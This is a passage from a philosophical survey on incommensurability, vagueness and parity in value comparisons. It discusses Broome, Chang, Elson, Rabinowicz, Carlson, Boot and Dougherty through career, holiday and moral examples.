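Broome credits this repair, the weak collapsing principle, to Carlson in 2013 and to Andersson and Herlitz in 2018. Under this principle, if Y is definitely not better than X, but it is not definite that X is not better than Y, then X is definitely *either better than Y or equally good*. This gives the right result in Elson's case, because France is better than Ireland on some sharpenings and equally good on all the others. The cases of Alf and Beth and of the cavaliers are handled in the same way.

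It still excludes a hard zone with vague edges. Suppose again that the hard zone for the two careers runs from 66,000 to 74,000, and that at 75,000 it is borderline whether the secure career is better than A.

1. A is definitely not better than the secure career at 70,000, which is in the hard zone, so A is definitely not better than the secure career at 75,000.
2. By the weak principle, on every sharpening the secure career at 75,000 is either better than A or equally good.
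3. It is not equally good on any sharpening. If it were, the lower salary of 70,000 would make the secure career worse than A on that sharpening, contrary to step 1.
4. The secure career at 75,000 is therefore better than A on every sharpening, so it is definitely better and not a borderline case.

The weak principle would be enough for Broome's argument against hard incommensurateness, but he declines to use it. He sees nothing attractive about it in its own right, and no reason to keep it once the original principle is given up. Carlson agrees with him, while Andersson and Herlitz take the opposite view.

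Broome's reluctance makes sense given how he argued for the original principle. He claimed that any asymmetry in X's favour is enough to make X better. Elson's case shows that X can have such an asymmetry in its favour and still be only equally good, so the claim is false and the weak principle needs some other support.

People who believe in hard zones will not accept the obvious argument for the weak principle, because it assumes that sharpenings have no gaps. On this assumption, one option is better or the two are equally good on every sharpening. So whenever Y is definitely not better than X, X is definitely at least as good as Y. The weak principle follows, and its second condition is unnecessary. But if sharpenings do have gaps, as believers in hard zones think, the weak principle rules out exactly the pattern that a vague edge would produce. It then comes close to assuming what Broome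 wanted to prove.

### Gradation without the principle

Broome's other formal argument is that the secure career gains steadily on A as its salary rises, and a hard zone would interrupt that gain. Where the comparison is vague, supervaluation explains the gain, because at a higher salary the secure career is better than A on more sharpenings.

Broome first offered greatervaluation as a general truth, but Andersson and Chang persuaded him that it is not one. Many properties have degrees that do not come from vagueness. For example, two colours can both be definitely red while one is redder than the other. For some properties, the ranking by these degrees can override the ranking that greatervaluation gives. In Elson's traveller example, France is a good destination on some sharpenings and Ireland is good on none, so unrestricted greatervaluation would wrongly make France definitely better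 than Ireland. More generally, it would imply the monadic collapsing principle and the mistaken verdict about Carlson's modified cavaliers.

Broome now uses the rule only to explain how vagueness *can* produce gradation. This is enough to show that his own view fits the intuition about rising pay, but it is a much weaker argument against hard zones. If gradation can have other sources, gradation in the middle of the range is not a sign of vagueness there. Broome concedes that something else might produce gradation in a hard zone, though he thinks showing this would require more assumptions and theory.

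### Elson's argument from economy

Elson rejects the collapsing principle but still thinks that incommensurateness is vagueness. Elson argued in 2017 that evaluative words are vague in any case, and that vague comparisons would produce something very like incommensurateness. Elson concluded that the burden of proof is on anyone who believes in a further phenomenon, in which all three ordinary relations definitely fail.

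To show that evaluative words are vague, he points out that they depend on other vague words. Suppose a pauper, a merchant and a king each give £5 a month to charity, and whether this is stingy depends only on whether the giver is rich. The king is definitely stingy and the pauper is definitely not. If the merchant is borderline rich, he must also be borderline stingy, since a definite answer either way would threaten the link between being stingy and being rich.

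Elson's account of comparisons uses a vague exchange rate. In his example, Katie is choosing between an expensive trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, and a cheaper beach holiday in Florida. Elson gives each holiday a score of αP + A, where P measures how good its price is, A measures adventure, and α is the weight on price. He supposes that it is vague whether α is 0.5 or 0.6. Let Florida score 80 for price and 20 for adventure, and let Churchill's scores vary.

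| Holiday | Price | Adventure | Score if α is 0.5 | Score if α is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 80 | 20 | 60 | 68 |
| Churchill | 30 | 48 | 63 | 66 |
| Churchill, slightly dearer | 29 | 48 | 62.5 | 65.4 |
| Churchill, more exciting | 30 | 60 | 75 | 78 |

Churchill scores higher than Florida on one weight and lower on the other, so neither is definitely better. A small price rise makes Churchill definitely worse than it was, but still leaves neither option definitely better than the other. If Churchill is exciting enough, it scores higher on both weights, so it is definitely better. The model also explains why two very different options are rarely definitely equally good, since their scores would have to match on every acceptable weight.

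Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggested to Elson that sport might provide cases with no exchange rate that could be vague. If all anyone knows is each competitor's rank in each event, and each of two competitors beats the other in some events, there may be nothing to weigh. Elson grants that such a system is coherent and would contain hard incommensurateness, but he doubts that real evaluations work like this. Sports convert ranks into points, and the difference between first and second place seems to matter more than the difference between thirty-first and thirty-second. A purely ranked system would also leave unsettled every comparison in which each option is better in some respect, yet a holiday that costs slightly more and is far better in every other way is better overall.

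Doing without the collapsing principle is somewhat awkward, because Elson then has to count Alf and Beth as incommensurate, although Beth is definitely not better and the case looks nothing like a choice between careers. He accepts this, because it is also unclear whether a department may hire Beth. More importantly, his argument allows that both vagueness and hard incommensurateness occur. It shows only that believing in both is unparsimonious if vagueness explains everything that needs explaining. Chang denies that vagueness explains everything, because she thinks an arbitrary stipulation can settle a vague case but not a hard choice.

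### A model with vague edges and a hard zone

In 2009 Rabinowicz described a hard zone with vague edges without contradiction, which would be impossible if Broome's original argument were sound. He understood one thing's being better than another as its being *required* to prefer it, and two things' being equally good as its being required to be indifferent between them. It may sometimes be permissible to prefer either, in which case neither is better and they are not equally good. Rabinowicz uses this case to define parity.

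Formally, he takes the class of all permissible preference orderings and counts X as better than Y if and only if every ordering in it ranks X above Y. To add vagueness, he lets it be borderline whether some orderings belong to the class, so that the class has several sharpenings. His own example is about adding a person to the population, but the careers example works the same way. S70 and S75 stand for the secure career at 70,000 and 75,000. Every permissible ordering ranks S75 above S70, which leaves five possibilities if the orderings have no gaps.

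| Ordering | From most to least preferred | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S75, A, S70 | definitely |
| 2 | S75, S70, A | definitely |
| 3 | S75, then A and S70 level | definitely |
| 4 | A and S75 level, then S70 | borderline |
| 5 | A, S75, S70 | borderline |

Suppose there are two sharpenings, one that admits only orderings 1 to 3 and one that admits all five. Ordering 1 ranks A above S70, ordering 2 ranks S70 above A, and both sharpenings admit both orderings. So A and S70 are definitely hard incommensurate. On the narrower sharpening, every permissible ordering ranks S75 above A, so S75 is better. On the wider one, it is also permissible to prefer A, so neither is better. It is therefore borderline whether S75 is better than A, but A is definitely not better than S75.

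The collapsing principle rules out this combination. The weak principle fails too, because on the wider sharpening S75 is neither better than A nor equally good. But "better than" is still asymmetric and transitive on both sharpenings, so the ordinary logic of comparatives and supervaluation do not imply either principle. Someone who believes in hard zones can therefore accept vague edges without contradiction.

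The model does not show that hard zones exist. Sugden (2009), in the companion paper *On modelling vagueness*, argued that every eligible answer to a ranking question is a complete and transitive ranking, and that vagueness consists in there being several eligible rankings. Someone who agrees could treat the five orderings as five sharpenings of "better than". It would then be merely vague how A compares with S70 and S75, and there would be no hard zone. The same orderings fit both views, which differ over whether it is definitely permissible to prefer A to S70 and definitely permissible to prefer S70 to A, or only vague which preference is correct.

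Defining "better" in terms of required preference also faces objections. Rabinowicz admits that the transitivity of "better than" seems to be a conceptual truth, whereas in his model it depends on a requirement that permissible preferences be transitive. He is not sure how to answer this. Gustafsson objects that "required to be preferred" lacks the comparative structure of "better".

Believers in hard zones can, however, use the model to answer Broome's argument from gradation. Suppose salaries of 68,000 and 72,000 are both in the hard zone. Every permissible ordering that ranks the secure career at 68,000 above A also ranks it above A at 72,000, because more pay is always preferred. If some permissible orderings place A between the two, more of them rank the secure career above A at 72,000 than at 68,000. Its standing against A improves as pay rises, even though it is definitely not better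 than A at either salary.

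## Parity as a fourth relation of value

A zone of hard incommensurateness is therefore at least possible, and anyone who believes in one has to explain how the options inside it compare. Raz and many others answer that the options are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that many of them are comparable, and that philosophers have overlooked the relation that holds between them.

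Her argument works by elimination and has three stages:

1. For some pairs of options, it is false that either is better and false that they are equally good.
2. Some of these pairs are nevertheless comparable.
3. These pairs are not borderline cases of "better than", "worse than" or "equally good".

If all three stages succeed, the trichotomy is false and a fourth relation, parity, holds between the options. Chang's main example compares Mozart with Michelangelo in creativity.

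An opponent might object that "incomparable" by definition means that none of the three standard relations holds, in which case stage 2 contradicts stage 1. Chang replies by imagining someone who recognises only "better" and "worse", and who therefore calls two equally good things incomparable. This person has overlooked a relation, not just used a word differently. So people must have some idea of comparability that does not depend on a fixed list of relations. Chang suggests that two things are comparable if some *positive* relation holds between them, one that describes how they compare. "Better than" is positive, while "not worse than" only excludes something.

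### The small-improvement argument

Stage 1 depends on the small-improvement argument, the pay-rise test from the career example. Ronald de Sousa introduced it in 1974, and Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later used it.

The argument starts from the judgement that neither option is better, and a defender of the ignorance view will ask how anyone can know this. Chang answers with a case in which the person comparing seems to be the authority on which option is better. Someone tastes coffee and jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. It would be odd if one of the drinks did taste better to her and she could never find out which.

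Andersson (2017), in *How It All Relates*, doubts that people have this authority over their own tastes. In a long row of drinks, the first and last could taste quite different even though nobody can taste the difference between neighbours. If only noticeable differences counted, each drink would taste exactly as good as the next, but the first and last might not taste equally good, so "equally good" would not be transitive. To avoid this, unnoticed differences have to count, and then people can be wrong about what tastes better to them. Chang accepts that such mistakes happen, but not that they explain the case of coffee and tea, where the difference in taste is obvious. Her answer is persuasive if the extra fragrance is easy to notice, because an unnoticed difference is too small to explain why a large improvement fails to settle the comparison.

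In Chang's other case, an appointments committee has studied everything two philosophers, Aye and Bea, have written. After long discussion, the members conclude that neither philosopher has shown more talent than the other. Chang thinks they have positive evidence for this and are not merely unsure. Judgements like theirs are common, and anyone who thinks all such judgements are mistaken should explain where people go wrong.

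She also gives an abstract version that does not depend on any particular judgement. Suppose one extra unit of pay can never turn the secure career from worse than A into better than A. Since it is worse at 50,000 and better at 90,000, there must be a salary in between at which it is neither. It cannot be equally good there, because half a unit less would then make it worse and half a unit more would make it better, so a one-unit increase would turn it from worse into better.

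Vagueness is a serious problem for this version. If the sharpenings of "better than" have no gaps, each one has a threshold, and a salary half a unit below it is worse while one half a unit above it is better. The claim that one unit never makes the difference is then false on every sharpening, although no particular unit definitely makes the difference. The claim seems true for the same reason that each step of the sorites does. Chang denies that the small-improvement argument is a sorites, but she allows that it may seem valid only because of vagueness, so she needs stage 3 to rule this out.

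In *The small improvement argument* (2008), Espinoza objects that the argument of that name does not separate incomparability from indeterminacy. Gustafsson replied in 2013 that the mere possibility of indeterminacy is not enough to defeat the argument. But he agreed that the argument fails, because the particular comparisons it uses may be indeterminate.

In the career example, neither career is definitely better at 70,000 or at 72,000, yet on every threshold one of the three standard relations holds. If "not better" in the premises means "not definitely better", the premises are true but stage 1 does not follow from them. If it means "definitely not better", stage 1 follows, but a defender of vagueness will reject the premises.

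Gustafsson and Espinoza argued that the two main premises of the small-improvement argument conflict in a version that concerns preferences. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) avoids this conflict by changing one of the premises. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses general principles about outcomes and lotteries to argue that no two lives are incomparable in value for the people who live them.

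### The chaining argument

Suppose stage 1 shows that Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative and that neither is more creative than the other. To show that they are still comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each is slightly worse than the one before in a single respect that matters to creativity, and otherwise the same. The last sculptor, Talentlessi, is very bad. Mozart is far more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are clearly comparable.

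Chang then works back up the series using what she calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. According to this principle, if two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. Mozart is therefore comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the one above that, and eventually with Michelangelo.

Chang accepts that the principle has exceptions. Suppose again that nobody can weigh one person's good against another's, so that a situation is better only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If you are at level 10 and I am at level 9, our situation is incomparable with one in which you are at 9 and I am at 10. But if your level in the second situation rises by one point, that situation becomes better than the first. Chang therefore limits the principle to cases where the relevant features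 can be traded off against each other, as pay can be against working conditions.

A long series of small changes may also introduce a new consideration. If a lawyer's salary rises step by step from $82,000 to $515,600, the lawyer joins the upper class at some point, which may itself affect how good the career is. Chang replies that this does not happen in every series, and her argument needs only one suitable pair of options.

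#### Is it a sorites?

In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that the chaining argument may be a sorites that relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Chang had anticipated this objection, arguing that hard cases are not borderline cases of the three standard relations and so, very plausibly, are not borderline cases of "comparable" either.

Elson points out that "comparable" can be vague even if Mozart and Michelangelo are definitely incomparable, because some of the sculptors between Michelangelo and Talentlessi may be borderline comparable with Mozart. Similarly, a large pile of sand is definitely a heap, even though there is no definite number of grains at which a pile becomes one.

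In the career example, this would be a hard zone with vague edges, which the counterexamples to Broome's collapsing principle leave possible.

If Chang insists that "comparable" has a sharp boundary, then some small change makes two comparable things incomparable, which her principle denies. Someone who believes in a sharp boundary would therefore reject the principle from the start. Elson concludes that the chaining argument gives people who believe in incomparability no new reason to give it up, though he does not claim to have shown that parity is impossible.

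Chang's best reply is that losing comparability would be an unusually large change, because there would no longer be any difference in value between the two things, not even a difference of zero. But parity has boundaries too, since at some point a rising salary makes the secure career better than A instead of on a par with it. If Chang says this boundary is vague, believers in incomparability can say the same about theirs.

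#### Does it assume its conclusion?

Andersson raised a different objection in *Parity and Comparability* (2016) and developed it the following year. Everything is comparable with itself, so if any two things differ by a finite number of small changes, each in one respect, and no such change can make comparable things incomparable, then everything is comparable with everything else. The principle therefore leads almost directly to the conclusion that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and it leaves hardly any room for incomparability apart from special cases like the one about wellbeing.

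An argument is not faulty just because its conclusion follows quickly from a premise. But the collapsing principle has little support beyond its intuitive appeal, and Chang's exceptions show that this appeal can mislead. Elson's account explains why the principle would seem true even if it were false.

Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, uses scores for pay and working conditions to explain where the principle might fail.

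| Career | Pay | Working conditions | Compared with the pleasant career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant career | 5 | 10 | |
| Badly paid career | 1 | 5 | worse in both respects |
| The same career, better paid | 6 | 5 | better paid, with worse conditions |
| The same career, very well paid | 10 | 5 | much better paid, with worse conditions |

Comparing the badly paid career with the pleasant one does not require deciding how much pay makes up for unpleasant conditions. Once the badly paid career's pay score rises above 5, the comparison does require this, and the dispute is about whether it can be decided. Chang could start instead from a career that pays a few cents more than the pleasant one but has far worse conditions. Boot replies that a few cents can be ignored, so this comparison involves no real weighing either.

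Chang could also start from a career that pays modestly better but has terrible conditions. Most people would call it worse overall, which suggests that they can weigh pay against conditions. Boot doubts that choosing even this career would be irrational. He adds that if it would be, we have moved from a case where only one choice is rational to one where both are, and he thinks this change may affect whether the options are comparable. Chang would deny that it does, since she thinks either choice can be rational even when the options are comparable. But she needs the principle to show that this happens, and being able to weigh pay against conditions in a one-sided case does not prove that people can do it in a close one.

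### Ruling out vagueness

In stage 3, Chang has to show that her cases are not borderline cases of the standard relations. She argues first that an arbitrary stipulation can settle a borderline case but not a hard comparison. Second, someone willing to call a borderline bald man bald is also willing to call him not bald. But Chang thinks people are inclined to say that Mozart is not more creative than Michelangelo, without also being inclined to say that he is.

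Ryan Wasserman replied in 2004 with a vague comparison between Harry, who has 100 hairs spread more or less evenly over his scalp, and Curly, who has 99 spread perfectly evenly. Andersson thinks most people would be willing to say that Harry is not balder than Curly, but is unsure whether they would be as willing to say that Harry is balder. If they would be less willing, vague comparisons show the same imbalance as Chang's cases. People may also say that Mozart is "not more creative" when they mean only that he is not clearly more creative, which is consistent with the vagueness view.

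Rabinowicz suggested to Andersson that Harry and Curly might be on a par, since baldness has more than one dimension. Andersson answers that many standard examples of vagueness would then turn out to be examples of parity. He also borrows a case from Elson that has only one dimension. Sarah has twenty heaps of sand, and Sally has fifteen heaps and ten borderline heaps, so it is vague which of them has more heaps. Andersson sees no obvious difference between people's reactions to this case and to Chang's cases. If he is right, we cannot distinguish parity from vagueness by what people are inclined to say, and stage 3 depends on the argument from stipulation.

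### What kind of relation is parity?

Even if the argument by elimination worked, it would show only that a fourth relation exists. Derek Parfit had suggested something similar in 1984, with the example of a novelist and two poets competing for a prize. The second poet is slightly better than the first, but neither poet is better or worse than the novelist. Parfit called this "rough comparability" and later wrote of "imprecise" equality. Andersson cannot see how this imprecision differs from vagueness, so a defender of parity has to say more about the relation.

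Chang (1997) describes differences in value as having a size and a direction. If one option is better, the difference has a size and favours that option. If the two options are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, she suggests, the difference is greater than zero but favours neither option. She compares this difference to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is 345 miles whichever city one starts from.

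Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, finds this comparison misleading. Distance belongs to a pair of cities, so one city cannot have more of it than the other in the way that one novel can be longer than another. If a difference in value reflects how good each option is, it will favour one of them. Chang might reply that the difference is one of kind, not amount. But if two options must have the same kind of value for one to be better or for them to be equally good, a difference of kind looks more like incomparability than parity.

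#### Carlson's definition

Carlson proposes to define parity using only the relation "better than". X is *almost better* than Y if X is not better than Y, but either everything better than X is also better than Y, or X is better than everything that Y is better than. Two options are on a par if neither is better than the other, and some third option is better than one of them and almost better than the other. A mirror-image condition uses a third option that is worse than one of them.

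Suppose the hard zone for the careers runs from 66,000 to 74,000 with sharp edges, pay comes in whole units, and the only options are A and the secure career at its various salaries. The secure career is better than A at every salary above 74,000, but not at 74,000 itself, so at 74,000 it is almost better than A. It is also better at 74,000 than at 70,000. By Carlson's definition, the secure career at 70,000 is therefore on a par with A.

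The definition also explains why parity is not transitive. The secure career at 70,000 is on a par with A, and A is on a par with the secure career at 72,000, but the secure career is better at 72,000 than at 70,000.

Carlson's definition also separates parity from some kinds of incomparability. In Chang's wellbeing example, you are at 10 and I am at 9 in one situation, and the levels are reversed in the other. If wellbeing has no highest or lowest level, these situations are not on a par. Any situation that is better than the first but not the second must leave me at 9. Since I am at 10 in the second situation, raising your wellbeing alone can never make such a situation better than the second, so it does not come close to being better in the way the definition requires. The mirror-image condition fails for a similar reason.

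But this does not prove that the careers are comparable. Someone who thinks that the secure career at 70,000 is incomparable with A can accept everything the definition implies about which salaries would make the secure career better than A. Carlson uses a strengthened version of the chaining argument to show that options which satisfy his definition are comparable, and he admits that there is no obvious way to defend this step without it. He does not claim that any options really are on a par.

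#### Rabinowicz's definition

On Rabinowicz's definition, two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. A person can prefer X, prefer Y, be indifferent, or have no settled attitude, which gives fifteen possible combinations of permissible attitudes. If the only permissible attitude is to have no settled one, the options are incomparable. Carlson notes that Rabinowicz distinguishes fourteen other relations, and that the seven that never permit a person to have no settled attitude imply full comparability.

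Rabinowicz's definition differs from Joshua Gert's earlier one, which is based on permissible *choice*. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, objects that Gert's definition cannot separate parity from incomparability. If two options are incomparable, choosing either is also not a mistake, because reason does not settle what to choose. Rabinowicz can separate them because in his model nobody may prefer either of two incomparable options to the other.

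Chang also objects to definitions of this kind because she thinks how two options compare is a separate question from how a person should respond to them. Some philosophers believe it is sometimes acceptable to choose an option that is good enough when a better one is available. If "better" meant "what one must choose", this view would be contradictory. Rabinowicz's definition avoids this contradiction because a person could be required to prefer an option without being required to choose it. But it still explains value in terms of how people should respond, whereas Chang treats parity as a basic relation of value.

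### Permissible preferences and sharpenings

Rabinowicz's permissible preferences look much like the sharpenings in Broome's account. In the earlier salary example, call the thresholds between 60,000 and 80,000 switching points. Each is a sharpening of "better than" on Broome's account, while on Rabinowicz's it describes the preferences of someone who is not making a mistake. For simplicity, suppose it is definite which preferences are permissible.

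| Claim | Switching points as sharpenings | Switching points as permissible preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The secure career at 85,000 is better than A | definitely true | definitely true |
| The secure career is better at 72,000 than at 70,000 | definitely true | definitely true |
| The secure career at 70,000 is better than A | borderline | definitely false |
| At 70,000, one of the three standard relations holds | definitely true | definitely false |
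| It is permissible to prefer the secure career at 70,000 | borderline | definitely true |
| It is permissible to prefer either option at 70,000 | definitely false | definitely true |

The last two entries in the middle column depend on the assumption that people should prefer whichever option is better. Each sharpening then allows only one preference, or requires indifference if its switching point is exactly 70,000. It is indeterminate which preference is correct, but no sharpening allows both.

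Suppose Ann prefers the secure career at 70,000 and Ben, whose circumstances and interests are the same, prefers A. If the careers are on a par, neither of them has made a mistake. On the vagueness view, it is definite that at least one of them has the wrong preference, but it may not be definite who does. Someone who is sure that both preferences are reasonable has some reason to favour parity. A defender of vagueness can reply that neither Ann nor Ben has *definitely* made a mistake, which may be all that people mean when they call both preferences reasonable.

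### Parity and justified choice

Chang thinks parity matters because she believes a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. On this view, many important choices cannot be justified if the options in hard cases are incomparable, as Raz holds. She argues that options on a par are comparable, and that choosing either is rationally permissible.

Boot argues that parity makes no practical difference. If two careers are incomparable, neither is better than the other, so a person may choose either. But they are not equally good, so she cannot treat the choice as unimportant. The same is true if the careers are on a par, and both views have to explain how a series of permissible choices can leave her with something worse than she could have had.

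Chang could reply that choosing either of two options on a par is rationally permissible, whereas choosing between incomparable options is neither rationally permissible nor impermissible. But Boot points out that Chang also lists choosing either of two incomparable options as permissible. Her position would be more consistent if she held that an option's being no worse than the alternative is not enough to justify choosing it. For example, the number four does not taste worse than the colour blue, but this does not justify choosing it. Raz can answer this point without appealing to parity, because he requires options to be rationally eligible before a person may choose between them.

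The standard test, that the chosen option be at least as good as every alternative, doesn't help Chang either, because an option on a par with another is neither better nor equally good. To count the choice as justified, she has to relax the test to require only that the option be comparable and not worse. Raz can relax it too, by requiring only that the option be eligible and not worse, but neither relaxed test determines which career a person should choose.

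Boot thinks this is a greater problem for public decisions than for private ones. A person choosing a career can settle the matter by an act of will, and the choice may help make her who she is. A government choosing between economic growth and environmental protection usually has no single will to appeal to, and it cannot tell those who lose out that the reasons for its decision were stronger.

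## What makes value vague, and whether stipulation can settle it

A person may save a friend's life even if a few strangers die as a result, but not if very many do. No exact number of strangers seems to mark the limit. In *Vague Value*, Tom Dougherty (2013) treats thirteen strangers as a borderline case, in which saving the friend is neither definitely permissible nor definitely impermissible. He asks what could make a moral word like "permissible" vague. Chang's case for parity depends partly on the answer, because the source of the vagueness determines whether a stipulation can settle a vague moral question.

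Dougherty also gives more everyday examples. There is no exact minimum number of milliseconds of pleasure that would make up for a broken toe, and no exact maximum number of cents that someone must spend on a taxi to keep a promise to be at a restaurant at seven. Vagueness can also arise where nothing varies by degrees. If moral responsibility consists of rationality, self-government and the capacity to act on moral considerations, someone with only two of these may be a borderline case.

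### Vagueness without competing values

Dougherty gives two reasons why explaining incommensurability, which is roughly what Chang calls parity, would not explain such cases. First, moral vagueness can occur where no values compete. There is arguably no precise point in an embryo's development at which destroying it becomes wrong, and it is hard to say which two values would be incommensurable here. Second, the limits of incommensurability are themselves vague. In a series like Chang's row of ever worse sculptors, the sculptors stop being incommensurable with Mozart somewhere, but no particular sculptor marks the change.

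Both points are compatible with Broome's view. The embryo is not a counterexample, because Broome claims that incommensurate options are cases of vagueness, not that every case of vagueness is a comparison between options. The series of artists has the kind of vague edge Dougherty describes only if there is a hard zone, and Broome denies that there is one. In a later handbook chapter, *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty is sympathetic to the vagueness view. If it can be vague whether Clare is a good artist, he sees no special reason to deny that it can be vague whether Clare or Dana is the better artist.

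The embryo is still a useful test of Chang's claim about stipulation, because it raises a vague moral question that is hard to redescribe as a case of parity.

### Boundaries nobody can know

One explanation of moral vagueness is epistemicism, which implies that saving the friend becomes wrong at some exact but unknowable number of strangers. Dougherty distinguishes two ways a word could get such a boundary. Only people's loose use of "bald" could fix its boundary, and critics of epistemicism find it hard to believe that loose use could fix an exact one. But if orangutans form a natural group with an exact membership, "orangutan" may refer to exactly that group even if people apply the word to it only roughly. Philosophers call a group that fixes a word's reference in this way a *reference magnet*.

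Dougherty uses *robust realism* for the view that moral properties are part of the basic structure of the world, whatever anyone believes about them. A robust realist can treat "permissible" like "orangutan". Other philosophers think that moral facts depend on human attitudes or conventions. They find an exact boundary for "permissible" about as hard to believe in as an exact boundary for "bald".

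On either version, there are moral facts that nobody can know. Suppose a promise to be on time requires someone to spend up to $35.41 on a taxi and no more. Nobody could discover this figure by reflection, so nobody could decide to take or refuse a taxi because of it. Several philosophers hold that a moral fact must be able to guide action, and epistemicists have to reject this. Rejecting it may matter less than it seems, because everyone knows that the promise requires spending five dollars and does not require spending five thousand. The unknowable facts concern only the amounts in between, where rival explanations of vagueness offer no guidance either.

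The other drawback is that permissibility can depend on a trivial difference. Suppose *n* is the smallest number of milliseconds of pleasure that makes up for a broken toe. An act that breaks someone's toe may then be permissible if it also gives them *n* milliseconds of pleasure, but wrong if it gives them *n* − 1. Dougherty thinks such a small descriptive difference is unlikely to make an important moral difference, so epistemicists may have to attach less importance to the line between permissible and wrong acts.

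An epistemicist could reply that wrongs come in degrees and that acts just over the line are only slightly wrong. This is plausible for toes but less so for the embryo, because few people think that wrongfully ending a human life could be only very slightly wrong. The debate is still open. Hawthorne's *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (2022) argues that various recent objections to the epistemicist account of moral vagueness fail.

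### Vague attitudes

Perhaps human attitudes make things valuable, and some of these attitudes are vague. David Lewis held that something is a value for a person if and only if she would desire to desire it, given full information and a vivid sense of what it would be like. If it is vague what she would desire, it is also vague what is valuable for her. This would fit the choice between careers, since a person's desires may not determine how much pay would make up for lost adventure.

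Value might be vague because the attitudes that create it are vague. Dougherty finds this idea promising but undeveloped. The most complete theory of vague attitudes, Stephen Schiffer's, is about belief. According to Schiffer, someone who looks at a borderline bald man has a special kind of partial belief that he is bald. Theories that base value on attitudes usually appeal to desire or disapproval, so they would need a new account of what makes a desire vague. The vagueness would also have to be in the desire itself. If it is only unclear whether the word "desire" applies to someone's state of mind, the vagueness is in language. Robust realists cannot use this explanation, since they deny that attitudes create value.

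### Undecided meanings

A more popular explanation is that moral words are vague because nobody has settled which of several precise meanings they have. This fits well with supervaluation, because each candidate meaning can serve as a sharpening.

A robust realist can accept a version of this view by supposing that several slightly different groups of acts are equally natural. Dougherty compares this to a case in which all living orangutans descend from an ape, Jasmine, whose genes differ slightly from theirs. A group that includes Jasmine may be exactly as natural as one that leaves her out, so "orangutan" does not definitely refer to either.

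Another possibility is that moral words get their vagueness from descriptive ones. For example, it might be borderline whether destroying a nineteen-week embryo is permissible because it is borderline whether the embryo is a person. Dougherty shows that this needs more support than it seems to. Most philosophers agree that whether the act is permissible depends on what the embryo is like, but it does not follow that the meaning of "permissible" depends on the conventions for using the word "person". That would follow if an act's permissibility depended on a law, or an imagined social contract, that contained the word "person". It would also follow if "permissible" meant the same as some descriptive phrase, much as G. E. Moore took some utilitarians to think that "right" means "productive of the most pleasure possible". Each of these assumptions is much more controversial than the claim that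 moral facts depend on descriptive ones.

On the simplest version, the conventions for "permissible" itself leave some acts undecided, just as those for "blue" leave some shades undecided. Robust realists cannot say this, because they think the property of permissibility exists independently of the word.

On all these versions, anyone who thought that there is one moral line, and that this line is what matters, has to accept that there are several equally good candidates for it. Suppose the largest number of strangers that a person may leave to die to save a friend could acceptably be anything from ten to sixteen. "Permissible" then has seven candidate meanings. Saving the friend and letting thirteen strangers die is permissible on four of them and wrong on the other three. None of the seven is definitely what the word means, and none has what Dougherty calls "a special ethical glow".

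*Vague Value* contains no rule for choosing in a borderline case, so accepting one of these explanations does not help someone decide between the friend and the thirteen strangers. Dougherty recommends that theorists adjust their views about vagueness and about the nature of morality until the two fit together.

### Chang's argument from stipulation

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang starts by asking whether the actor Jason Statham is bald. Suppose he is a borderline case. Anyone who needs an answer can stipulate that he is bald or that he is not, and Chang thinks this settles the question. In supervaluationist terms, the person picks one sharpening of "bald", and nothing in the language favours a different one.

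Now suppose someone is comparing a career in investment banking with one in interior design, and none of the three standard relations seems to hold. She can stipulate that banking is better, but according to Chang the question of how the careers compare is then just as open as before. Chang calls this a *resolutional remainder*. Her argument has three steps:

1. Arbitrary stipulation can close any vague question.
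2. Arbitrary stipulation never closes a hard comparison.
3. Hard comparisons are therefore not vague.

Chang calls a comparison "hard" when the options are different in kind and none of the standard relations seems to hold. The dispute is over whether such comparisons are also hard in Broome's sense.

Chang is interested only in what she calls *intrinsic resolution*, which depends solely on facts about how the items relate. A million-dollar reward for choosing banking would be a reason to choose it but would not show that banking is the better career.

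Chang also denies that the remainder is a feeling. Constantinescu, in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, and Robert Williams had suggested that choices between careers seem unsettled because they are important and leave people anxious or regretful. Chang answers with a teacher who has to judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, Timmy's or Tommy's. Little depends on the answer, and the teacher may not be anxious. But Chang thinks that if the teacher arbitrarily picks Timmy's, it remains an open question how the paintings compare in beauty.

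If the careers are on a par, the remainder is easy to explain, because nobody can make one career better than the other by stipulating that it is. But it would be just as easy to explain if the careers were incomparable, or if one were better and nobody knew which. So the argument at most rules out vagueness, and Chang needs other arguments to show that the careers are on a par. It doesn't rule out every account of vagueness either. Epistemicists think Statham definitely is or definitely is not bald, so they have no reason to agree that a stipulation closes the question. The argument mainly challenges people who, like Broome, think borderline questions have no definite answer.

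The way people argue about value gives the second step some support. Elson appeals to vague exchange rates, and Chang replies that arguing about such rates is an ordinary part of moral and political philosophy. She holds that people who trade off the components of justice differently have rival conceptions of justice, and are not merely making the word "just" precise in different ways. She is right that nobody could win such an argument by picking a rate at random. But good arguments may rule out some rates and still leave more than one, and Elson can say that the vagueness is in the remaining range.

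### "Red" and "permissible"

In *Vague Value*, Dougherty imagines someone who is looking at a reddish-orange patch and cannot decide whether to call it red. She then learns that the conventions for using "red" don't settle whether this shade counts. Dougherty thinks she should then lose interest in the question, since she knows what the patch looks like and how people may describe it.

Now suppose someone has to decide whether to destroy a nineteen-week foetus. She knows the biological facts, and she learns that the conventions for using "permissible" do not settle whether the word applies to this act. Learning this does not help her decide what to do.

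Dougherty allows that a borderline shade can cause practical trouble too. If someone orders you to bring "the red object" and there are two borderline red objects, you cannot comply. But the order is a bad one, and there is nothing more to work out about the objects' colour.

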